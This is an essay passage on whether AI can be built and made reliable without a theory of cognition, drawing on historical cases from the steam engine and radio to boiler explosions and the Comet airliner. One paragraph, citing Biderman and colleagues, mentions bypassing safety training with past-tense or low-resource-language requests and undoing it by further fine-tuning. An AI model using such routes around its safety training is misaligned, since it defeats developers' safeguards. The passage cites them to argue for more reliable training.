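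Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that simulating a brain would reproduce its experience, just as simulating a sum produces a real sum. If replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts, one at a time, changed her experience, then at some point replacing less than a tenth of her brain would make a difference. The silicon circuit for that part could be installed beside the matching neurons, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might turn her experience of red into an experience of blue. But the silicon does the same job as the neurons, so she would go on saying and remembering exactly the same things, and couldn't notice the change. Chalmers finds it absurd that experience could switch back and forth unnoticed, so he concludes that the silicon must preserve it.

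The argument depends on a silicon part that does exactly the same job as a neuron. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Brinz quotes, thinks a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate than a digital chip. If neurons also influence one another through fields, the replacement would have to produce those fields too, and Hales could say that the replacement was then his own chip. Chalmers could reply that a digital circuit might calculate the effects of the field and deliver them to the neighbouring cells another way. No one can currently build either part. Someone could also accept that the person wouldn't notice the replacement and still think her experience had changed, though it is hard to say what would count as evidence for that.

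### Which physics to copy

Hales proposes building a mind before understanding it, but the builder would still have to decide which parts of the brain to copy. The Wrights left out feathers and flapping because they wanted lift, which they could measure.

Electromagnetism by itself is too broad a choice. Hales and Ericson say that the brain's unconscious processes also consist entirely of electromagnetic fields. They suppose that conscious processes have some special structure but don't claim to know what it is. They also admit that no existing theory of fields explains why any structure should produce experience.

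Other researchers would copy different things. In an earlier theory, Hales gave a special role to effects around individual ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane, though *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* criticises the theory for not specifying what these effects do with information. Johnjoe McFadden, in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025), treats the brain as a digital computer made of neurons and a second computer that works with the field the neurons produce together. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) announces artificial neurons that copy the electrochemical behaviour of brain cells, chiefly to make smaller chips that use less energy. Brinz works out that, under one well-known model of the brain, a duplicate would need moving ions and connections that respond to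 dopamine and change over both short and long periods, so the dopamine requirement alone might rule out Hales's chip.

Hales said in the 2019 discussion that anyone could put their favourite physics on a chip and find out whether it was essential. Another participant, Steve Richfield, asked how Hales would debug such a chip, saying it is nearly impossible to fix something without knowing how it should work. Hales replied that you can only call something a "bug" if you already know what is right, whereas he would be learning from nature.

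Building without a theory can work when the builder can recognize an improvement. Smeaton didn't know how hot steam produces work, but he knew how much water his engine had raised. Hales could use tests of learning in the same way, keeping whichever physics made the chip learn better. But he has no such measure for experience. A builder could copy the fields, leave out whatever matters for experience, and not realize that the resulting chip learned quickly but felt nothing.

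## Whether AI can be built without a theory of cognition

Most AI developers already work on ordinary computers in much the way Hales could work on his chip. They train a program, measure how well it performs, and keep the changes that help. They have no accepted theory of cognition, a general account of what thinking is and how a system must be organised to do it. Those who think they can manage without one often appeal to history:

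1. Useful technologies have often come before the theories that explain them.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. People can therefore build AI without a theory of cognition.

The first step is true, but it shows only that people can sometimes succeed without a theory. The argument depends mostly on the second step, unless practice comes before theory so regularly that AI would be a strange exception. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Facebook, made a claim of that kind in 2017.

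### Alchemy at a conference

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of Berkeley received an award at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, for a paper that had stood the test of time. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi complained in his acceptance speech that the field relied more and more on effective tricks that people understood very poorly. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017).

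One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network so that their average and spread stay steady. Two Google researchers introduced it in 2015, and networks trained much faster with it. They thought it worked by reducing the drift in each layer's inputs as the earlier layers change. In 2018 a team at MIT tested this by adding random noise after the rescaling, which made the inputs drift a lot. The networks still trained about as fast as they did without the noise. The explanation was probably wrong even though the technique worked, as with Liebig's explanation for searing steak.

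LeCun replied within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers' inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave these examples:

- the lens and the telescope came before the theory of optics
- the steam engine came before thermodynamics
- the aeroplane came before aerodynamics
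- radio and data communication came before information theory
- the computer came before computer science.

LeCun also explained the pattern by saying that theorists like simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had already led most researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years. They did so partly because nobody could prove that training a neural network would reach a good solution. They preferred methods that came with proofs, even where neural networks worked better. LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

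Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* shows that the two men disagreed less than it seemed. Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up progress, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small parts of a system, so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun had picked up by running thousands of tests. He was mostly asking for causal understanding. A researcher who knows what batch normalization does to a small network can guess when to leave it out, even without a general theory of learning.

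Rahimi and several colleagues followed this up with a paper in April 2018. According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, the paper documented cases of the problem and proposed ways to make the field more rigorous, such as removing the parts of a system one at a time to find out which of them matter.

The word "alchemy" came up again a few years later in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*. The article describes how LeCun defended deep learning as an engineering science, in which people invent things by intuition and tinkering and explain them afterwards. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, answered that LeCun's generation still wanted the explanation, but he thought many of the younger people building language models didn't.

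### Checking the list

Every item on LeCun's list is true of the theory he names. For several of them, though, an earlier theory had already helped.

Dutch spectacle-makers were selling telescopes by 1608. Only three years later, in 1611, Johannes Kepler published an account of how their lenses form an image. He used his theory to propose a telescope with a wider field of view, so theory began to improve the device almost at once. Willebrord Snell found the exact law by which light bends at a glass surface in about 1621.

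Newcomen's engine came before thermodynamics but after the discovery of air pressure. The Wrights flew before there was an accepted theory of lift, so the aeroplane is probably LeCun's best example.

Telegraph and radio operators had sent messages for decades before Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948. But radio relied on James Clerk Maxwell's 1860s theory of electromagnetism, so whether radio preceded its theory depends on which theory one means.

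The computer is the most doubtful case. Pothos and Widdows point out that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing worked out the theory of computing in the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer. But Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941 without drawing on Turing's work, so a theory can come before a technology without being necessary to build it.

Almost any technology has some theory before it and some after it, so a claim that either theory or technology "almost always" comes first is easy to defend if you can choose afterwards which theory to count. In AI, calculus, probability and the theory of computing came before neural networks that could write an essay, but there is still no theory of cognition.

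### Radio and the chain reaction

Radio began with a theory rather than with tinkering. Maxwell's equations implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through space as waves, at a speed he calculated from laboratory measurements of electricity to be about 310,000 kilometres a second. This was very close to the best measurement of the speed of light, so he concluded that light was such a wave. His equations also allowed waves far too long for the eye to see. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced them with electric sparks and detected them across a room with a loop of wire. Pothos and Widdows see this as a new relationship between science and technology, because the theory had led to something people would hardly have imagined without it.

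Practice was again ahead of theory in 1901, when Guglielmo Marconi reported receiving a radio signal across the Atlantic. Physicists had expected the waves to travel in straight lines rather than follow the Earth's curve. The following year two engineers suggested that a layer high in the atmosphere was reflecting them.

The nuclear chain reaction depended on theory even more. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a reaction in which one neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons, which split further atoms. He didn't yet know of any element that would do this. In 1938 physicists discovered that uranium atoms could split, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first reactor, in Chicago.

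What matters is the average number of new neutrons, k, that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, a single neutron produces a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons before the reaction dies out. That is 10 neutrons if k is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. A pile of uranium and graphite slightly too small to do this produces almost no heat, so someone who built one without a theory would have had little reason to make it bigger. Fermi's team measured k in a series of smaller piles, and used the theory to predict how large the final one had to be.

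A poor steam engine still pumps some water, so its builder can tell whether a change has helped. This feedback may be the most important difference between technologies that people can develop by trial and error and those they can't. Language models are more like the steam engine, since a slightly better model predicts text slightly better. But nobody knows whether a series of such improvements can lead to general intelligence.

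### What a list of successes leaves out

LeCun lists only technologies that worked. Like the Wrights, Samuel Langley had no accepted theory of lift, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew.

Suppose 100 inventors have no theory and 10 have one, and that five of the first group and four of the second succeed. A historian who studied only the nine successes would find that most came before their theory, even though 95 per cent of the inventors without a theory failed, compared with 60 per cent of those with one. Estimating AI developers' chances of success from history would require counting the failures too, and most of those left few records.

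Two American studies in the 1960s did at least count systematically, though they counted research that contributed to successful technologies. The first was *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists compared 20 recent weapons and other military systems, including missiles, mines, a radar and a transport aircraft, with older equipment that did roughly the same job. They looked for science and technology that the older equipment hadn't used, and traced it back to "events" in which somebody had a new idea and tested it. Each team had about three months and went back no further than 1945.

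The teams identified 710 events and classified 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only two events, or 0.3 per cent, came from basic research not aimed at a practical problem.

Scientists objected strongly to Hindsight's findings. AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal officials also doubted that the findings bore directly on the usefulness of basic research in general. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, partly agreed. He warned readers not to use the figures to judge the value of all scientific knowledge, since engineers had learned Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids, or reached nuclear power just by looking for new sources of energy.

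The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, sponsored the second study. The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. The researchers traced each one back as far as they could, in some cases to the 1850s. They sorted the events that led to the innovations into research with no practical aim, research with a practical aim, and development. About 70 per cent were research with no practical aim.

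The usual explanation for the difference, that Hindsight looked back only about 20 years, accounts for much of it but not all. About 70 per cent of the TRACES events without a practical aim had happened at least 20 years before the innovation. Out of every 100 TRACES events, 70 had no practical aim, so a 20-year limit would remove about 49 of those and leave 21. Even if the limit removed none of the other 30, research without a practical aim would still make up 21 of the remaining 51 events, or 41 per cent, far more than Hindsight's 0.3 per cent.

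The rest of the gap must come from which cases the two studies chose and how they classified them. Hindsight examined improvements to existing kinds of weapon, where one would expect mostly engineering, while TRACES examined new inventions. Both gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a better connector. Each study's result also suited its sponsor's budget interests.

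Neither study tested LeCun's claim. Research without a practical aim often produces measurements instead of theories, and some theories come from engineers with very practical aims, as Carnot's did. The two studies do suggest that the answer depends on the kind of technology. People improving a familiar device seem to need little new science, while those inventing a new kind of device often draw on science that is decades old. It isn't obvious which description fits AI.

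### Three lessons from flight

People who argue about AI often use the history of flight, and they draw different lessons from it.

In 1991 the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks told a parable about engineers of the 1890s who want to build a flying machine. A time machine takes them to the 1980s, where they spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They go home convinced that flight is possible and make great progress in copying the reclining seats and double-glazed windows. Brooks was mocking researchers who built separate pieces of human reasoning, such as planning, without asking what intelligence does for an animal moving around in the world. Someone who copies a thing without understanding it may copy the wrong parts, which is also a risk with Hales's chip.

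Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes, two computer scientists, made nearly the opposite complaint in the 1990s. Inventors had wasted years on flapping wings and succeeded only after they stopped imitating birds and studied lift and control. Ford and Hayes thought AI researchers were making the same mistake by trying to build machines that could pass for human in conversation. They wanted researchers to look for principles of intelligence that apply to both people and machines, as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aeroplanes.

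Language models fit neither lesson well. Their developers ignored Ford and Hayes's advice by training them to imitate human writing. But they didn't copy the way people produce that writing, which would be more like flapping. They also avoided the mistake of the engineers in the 747, because they used a measurement to decide which parts to keep.

Brooks later used flight to make a different point in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares current AI to aeroplanes, which transformed the world and kept getting better, and reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to a winged aircraft will get it there, because there is no air on the way. He argues that AI researchers will need the equivalent of a rocket, which works on different principles, and that they don't know how much gravity they have to overcome.

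For real rockets, engineers can calculate this. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation in 1903, the year of the Wrights' first powered flight:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape from Earth. If its exhaust speed is 4.4 kilometres a second, which is good for a chemical rocket, it must weigh about 13 times as much full as empty, ignoring air resistance and other losses. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the escape speed doubles and the ratio rises to about 160. Brooks uses such a planet as an example of where chemical rockets probably wouldn't be enough.

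Spaceflight is therefore another technology in which theory came first, and Brooks is right that there is no such equation for intelligence. But this also counts against his own forecast, because if nobody can calculate how far away human-level intelligence is, nobody can know that it is out of reach of current methods. Brooks admits that he already held his beliefs when he found the analogy. A commenter on his post made another good objection. There are many useful things to build between today's AI and a human mind, unlike in the empty space between the Earth and the Moon, and building them may teach people what a mind is.

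### What goes into a language model

People who train language models know a great deal, though little of it is about thinking. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients. The first is the architecture, a long chain of simple mathematical operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. The second is the data. The third is a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss, and the fourth is a rule for changing the parameters to reduce it. The basic rule is

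new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is how fast the loss rises as a parameter increases. If a parameter is 0.50, with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, its new value is 0.48. The computer does this for billions of parameters at once and repeats it many thousands of times.

A language model's task is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people have written. Pothos and Widdows note that nobody gives it rules of grammar, formulas of logic or an organised store of facts, which most AI researchers worked on in the later twentieth century. Some of its components come from ideas about the brain, since the first artificial neurons of the 1940s and 1950s were rough models of real ones. But developers kept these components because they worked, and changed them freely.

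Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that "what we build is a process which builds the thing," as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. This distinction matters for the argument from history because Watt could say what every part of his engine was for, even without thermodynamics, whereas an AI developer can give the purpose of each part of the training process but not of each parameter in the finished model.

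Developers also have an advantage that engine builders lacked. They can train models on trillions of words that record the results of human thinking, including proofs, arguments, jokes and instructions, and they do not need a theory of thought to collect them. This may be why the lack of a theory has mattered so little, though that lack could matter more for abilities that people rarely write down.

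### A table of lift coefficients for text

Training a large model costs many millions of dollars, so developers want to know in advance how well it will do. They use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of smaller models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is that from too little data.

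The team trained more than 400 models and estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, *a* as 0.34 and *b* as 0.28. They then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data. The formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters, but only 300 billion tokens:

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

A model would have a loss of 1.94 if it gave the correct next token a probability of 14.4 per cent every time, and a loss of 1.99 if it gave it 13.6 per cent. The two models took about the same amount of computing to train, so the formula implied that DeepMind had made Gopher too big and trained it on too little text. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tests, and other developers began to use more data.

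In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the formula didn't fit it well. They estimated 1.8172 for E, 482.01 for A, 2085.43 for B, 0.3478 for *a* and 0.3658 for *b*. With these values, the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is only about half as large.

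The correction also made the formula consistent with Chinchilla's design. If a developer has divided a computing budget well between parameters and data, 1 per cent more of either should reduce the loss by about the same amount. With the 2022 values, 1 per cent more parameters would reduce Chinchilla's loss by 0.00028 and 1 per cent more data by 0.00046, so by its own formula the team should have built a smaller model and used even more data. With the corrected values, both reductions are about 0.00028.

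A scaling law is a pattern found by measurement, like the Wrights' tables of lift coefficients, and it also becomes less reliable outside its tested range. Two published fits of the Chinchilla scaling law differ in predicted loss by only about 0.04 for Chinchilla itself, but by 0.13 for a model of unlimited size with unlimited data, which nobody can test. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases, which people also found by measurement and explained later.

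The formula doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 1 to 99 per cent. The model has learned arithmetic, but someone who saw only the average loss could easily miss this, because it has fallen by less than 0.005.

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when the underlying improvement is gradual. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. Whole-answer accuracy rises to about 35 per cent when per-digit accuracy is 90 per cent, and to about 90 per cent when it is 99 per cent. A developer who has measured accuracy on single digits could therefore predict the jump. But somebody first has to think of testing arithmetic, because the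 scaling law does not specify which abilities to test.

### Claims that theory had to come first

In 2012, the physicist David Deutsch argued that nobody would create a general artificial intelligence without a breakthrough in philosophy. He thought programmers first needed a theory of how people create new explanations, because otherwise they wouldn't know what to program. Many earlier AI researchers had held a milder version of this view. According to Pothos and Widdows, these researchers set aside the study of learning because they thought they first had to work out how to represent knowledge.

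Developers have built AI systems with at least some abilities without a theory of cognition. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. That was enough for a gold medal, though their developers had no theory of how mathematicians find proofs. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that neural networks perform a wide range of tasks better than people do, and that theory plays little part in the daily work of building them.

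Deutsch could reply that solving a problem someone has set is different from creating a new explanation. The linguist Noam Chomsky has a similar defence of his 1957 claim that models based on probabilities give no particular insight into basic problems of grammar. The fact that language models now write grammatical English doesn't prove him wrong, because we may learn nothing about why sentences are correct from a machine that produces them.

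Others deny that good results on many tasks amount to general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence by itself, since a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developer has prepared for. Pothos and Widdows rate chatbots more highly, and think their remaining limitations are that they have no body and apparently no awareness.

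These critics disagree about what is missing, partly because there is no theory of cognition to show whether learning efficiency, a body or something else is essential. Without one, developers can still improve a system on any agreed test, but they can't settle whether the tests cover everything that matters. This only partly weakens the argument from history. It leaves open whether anyone has built a general intelligence, but gives no reason to think that they need a theory before they can build one.

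### Whether theory will catch up

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to emerge and call it "learning mechanics". They point out that researchers can record every number in a network at every step of its training, which is more than a physicist can do with a gas. Developing the theory is difficult because there are so many numbers and they interact in such complicated ways.

Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks that people can analyse completely. In one of the simplest, the network multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, and has to learn that their product, w, should be 1. If both parameters start out equal and the steps are very small, w grows at a rate proportional to

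2w(1 − w)

At w = 0.01 the rate is about 0.02, at w = 0.5 it is 0.5, and at w = 0.99 it is about 0.02 again. The network learns almost nothing at first, then learns quickly, then slows down. Nothing new enters the network when the fast phase begins. Larger networks sometimes improve similarly abruptly, and the simple case suggests a possible reason, but it can't show that the same reason applies.

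A second part of their evidence is already useful in practice. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets bigger, and finding it by trial on a huge model would be very expensive. Theorists have worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly the same, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Durand and Lesley's rule about similar propellers likewise let engineers apply wind tunnel results from small propellers to large ones.

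Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, published a month earlier, thinks practice may always stay ahead of theory. He argues by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model with rules they can read, those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s in which engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as "if this, then that". But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so he concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

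The proof doesn't work as it stands. Cheng needs to show that every possible set of readable rules would fail, but the expert systems that failed contained only the rules people had managed to write by then.

Cheng illustrates his deeper reason with the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, who cuts up an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has just pushed. Cheng thinks rules and words can't capture such knowledge because they come in separate pieces, while everything in the skill varies continuously and affects everything else. This fits Ryle's clever cook and would explain why expert systems disappointed people. But mathematics can describe quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. For example, astronomers predict the planets' positions very well, although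 the planets all pull on one another.

Cheng and Simon's group also mean different things by explanation. Cheng asks for rules that give the model's behaviour on every possible input. Simon and colleagues want to predict averages and other broad features of training, and compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world. Engineers can calculate the pressure in a steam cylinder without following every molecule. Both sides could therefore be right, because theorists could predict how a model's loss will fall even if nobody could fully explain a particular answer it gives.

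The evidence so far supports Simon's group's view that some theory will come, since parts of it already save developers money. Cheng is more persuasive about the past. He points out that Shannon was already studying next-letter prediction in 1948, and that over the next seven decades no theory predicted that a machine trained on such a task would learn to reason or hold a conversation. Developers discovered these abilities by training such machines.

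Even a complete theory of training would not be a theory of cognition. A developer might use it to predict how quickly a network will learn and which patterns it will learn first. But it would apply equally to a network that forecasts the weather or reads handwritten postcodes, so it would not be enough to determine which trained networks think, if any do. A theory of cognition would have to determine that and also cover people, who may not learn by anything like the same rule.

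## Whether AI can be made reliable without a theory of how it works

Developers have built useful language models without a theory of cognition. Showing that a model won't fail badly is a separate task, because a device is useful if it works often enough, but a guarantee also has to cover uses that nobody has tried. For example, canners could preserve food in small tins for years and still be wrong to assume that the same method would work for large ones.

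Engineers in dangerous industries set out such a guarantee in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and AI researchers borrowed the idea much later. A safety case doesn't have to prove that nothing can go wrong. The AI company Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee for an AI system is probably infeasible, and that the ideal would be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

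### One hundred and twenty right answers

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a valid safety case needs a theory of the device that people can reason with, and tests that confirm the theory. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, Worden says, we know only that those 120 answers are right. We trust an ordinary calculator because we know its method and can prove that the method works for every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table. A full description of the network would list billions of connection strengths, and the only way to find out what output they produce for a given input is to run the network.

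This underrates testing. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers in the table are wrong and the tester picks sums at random. The chance of 120 right answers in a row is then

0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002

A tester who gets 120 right answers and no wrong ones can be 95 per cent confident that the table's failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent, without knowing how the table works. This figure comes from a rule of thumb that puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n after n successes and no failures.

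The rule holds only if people later use the program on the same mixture of sums. It also requires a huge number of tests when a single failure would be a disaster. Aviation authorities want the probability of a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aeroplane.

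Engineers avoid this by using what they know about how the parts fit together. Suppose an aeroplane has two pumps and crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the pumps fail independently, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, which is feasible to test, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But if contaminated fluid can stop both at once, the true figure may be thousands of times higher, and only someone who understands the system would think to check for this.

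Worden uses "theory" to mean an account that predicts a device's outputs from its inputs. It needn't explain why, so a simple measured regularity could qualify. That makes his claim easier to defend. However, he also writes that engineers "have always understood the devices they make", and gives the steam locomotive as an example. A locomotive almost never leaves its rails, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. The point about rails is good, but a locomotive also has a boiler, and engineers argued for decades about why boilers exploded.

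In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a milder claim. They object to the habit of training a model first and patching its bad behaviour afterwards, which they compare to film-makers' promise to "fix it in post". The patches are often weak. Researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a forbidden request in the past tense or in a language with little training text, and further training on harmless data can undo its effects.

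Biderman and colleagues want a theory of training that would let developers predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties developers want. They accept that patches are often necessary in the meantime, but argue that without such a theory developers can't anticipate failures, and a fix for one model may not work on the next. They cite flight as a precedent, which in their view became predictable engineering only with modern aerodynamics.

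### Exploding boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, during the *Washington*'s trial run on the Ohio River. About 230 steamboats blew up over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

In 1817 a committee in Philadelphia investigated boiler explosions and couldn't work out what caused them. It still recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and that people test boilers much as they tested gun barrels. The advice was sensible and required little more than knowing that too much pressure is dangerous, but the state legislature ignored it.

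Engineers had plenty of explanations for boiler explosions. One respected engineer thought that an overheated boiler would turn any added water instantly into explosive steam. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and manufacturers, tested such ideas with money from the US Treasury. Its investigators built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one. When they added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion. The investigators gradually raised the pressure in a boiler at an abandoned quarry, and it still exploded.

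The investigators also found a fault in the safety plugs that French law required on steamboat boilers. The plugs were made of an alloy that melted at a set temperature and gave warning or let out steam, but steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plugs unreliable. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, where heat could reach it but pressure couldn't. Another team measured the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures.

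When the Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, it had disproved several explanations, gained some understanding of the causes and made useful measurements, but it had no general theory of why boilers fail. It recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House of Representatives refused to act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April with more than 300 passengers aboard, of whom 117 survived. The law that followed required inspections but gave inspectors almost no way to stop a dangerous boat. A stronger law created a proper inspection service in 1852.

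New safety devices didn't always help. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced under the 1852 law, as a failure of "scientific technology". False explanations also survived the experiments. *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of old writing about heating, lists an 1872 magazine article still refuting the idea that electricity made boilers explode. The British engineer William Fairbairn had more success by examining burst boilers one at a time. According to Electric Scotland, he traced an 1850 explosion at Halifax to a weak part, and an 1853 explosion at Blackburn, which killed seven people, to a defective boiler.

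The most useful theory was simple mechanics. Steam tries to split a cylindrical boiler along its length, and the stress this puts on the plate is

pressure × radius ÷ thickness

After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote rules for building boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then prepared a code that every state could adopt, the 1914 edition, which it published in 1915. The code set the highest working pressure for a boiler shell at

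(plate strength × thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × 5)

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and a joint efficiency of 80 per cent would in theory hold a pressure of about 733 pounds per square inch, but the code allows it about 147.

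The safety factor of 5 allows for rust, bad rivets, hidden flaws and anything else the formula leaves out. Nobody derived it from a theory of how boilers fail. Later editions reduced it to 4 and then 3.5 as steel, welding and inspection improved. Engineers used better knowledge to save metal but kept a margin.

Inspectors caught many of the problems that the safety margin was meant to cover. By January 1888 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects, according to *Steam*, a handbook by the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox. An explanation quoted in the handbook says that boilers made of many narrow water tubes were safer because they divided their stored energy into small portions, so a break would almost certainly stay local. In total, they stored about as much energy as some ordinary boilers. Engineers could therefore make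 a failure less harmful without being able to predict when it would happen.

About a century and thousands of boiler explosions separated the explosion of the steamboat *Washington* from the ASME boiler code. Mechanics supplied the formula for boiler strength, and most of the rest came from testing, margins, inspection and law. Ignorance doesn't explain all of the delay, since Congress already had the Franklin Institute's recommendations when the steamboat *Moselle* exploded.

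### The Comet's windows

De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. Its designers knew modern aerodynamics and knew about metal fatigue, in which repeated loads crack a part that could easily bear any one of them. August Wöhler had measured the effect in railway axles in the 1850s and 1860s. Engineers also knew that stress concentrates around the corners of an opening. But they couldn't calculate the stress accurately for a reinforced window in a curved cabin, so de Havilland relied largely on tests.

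On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers looked for possible causes and made dozens of changes, many to guard against an engine fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, because the changes had not fixed the cause of the first crash.

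Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank, with its wings sticking out of the sides. They repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight and let it out again, while jacks bent the wings. Compressed air would have torn the cabin apart when it cracked, but water hardly compresses, so a crack would release little energy and leave the evidence in place. The cabin split from the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including some 1,200 real flights before the test. Wreckage from the sea off Elba showed a similar fatigue crack at an opening in the roof.

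De Havilland had already tested part of a cabin, which survived about 18,000 pressurizations. The aeroplanes that crashed had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurized flights. The main reason for the difference was that engineers had first used the same test section to check the cabin's strength, at up to twice its working pressure. They had not done this to any cabin that carried passengers. The high pressure stretched the metal slightly at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those corners, which delayed cracking in the later test.

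The water tank result would also have been misleading on its own. An engineer who divided 3,060 flights by three for safety would have allowed 1,020, but the second Comet failed after about 900. Fatigue lives vary widely even among similar parts, which is a reason to test several and use a large margin.

Manufacturers afterwards fatigue-tested complete airframes that they hadn't first overloaded. In the 1950s American regulators also began to accept "fail-safe" structures, which allowed the aeroplane to land safely after a main part broke. Like the narrow tubes in a boiler, these structures limited the damage from a failure nobody had predicted. But a crack can go unnoticed until the backup fails as well. That happened in 1977 to a Boeing 707 freighter near Lusaka, killing six people.

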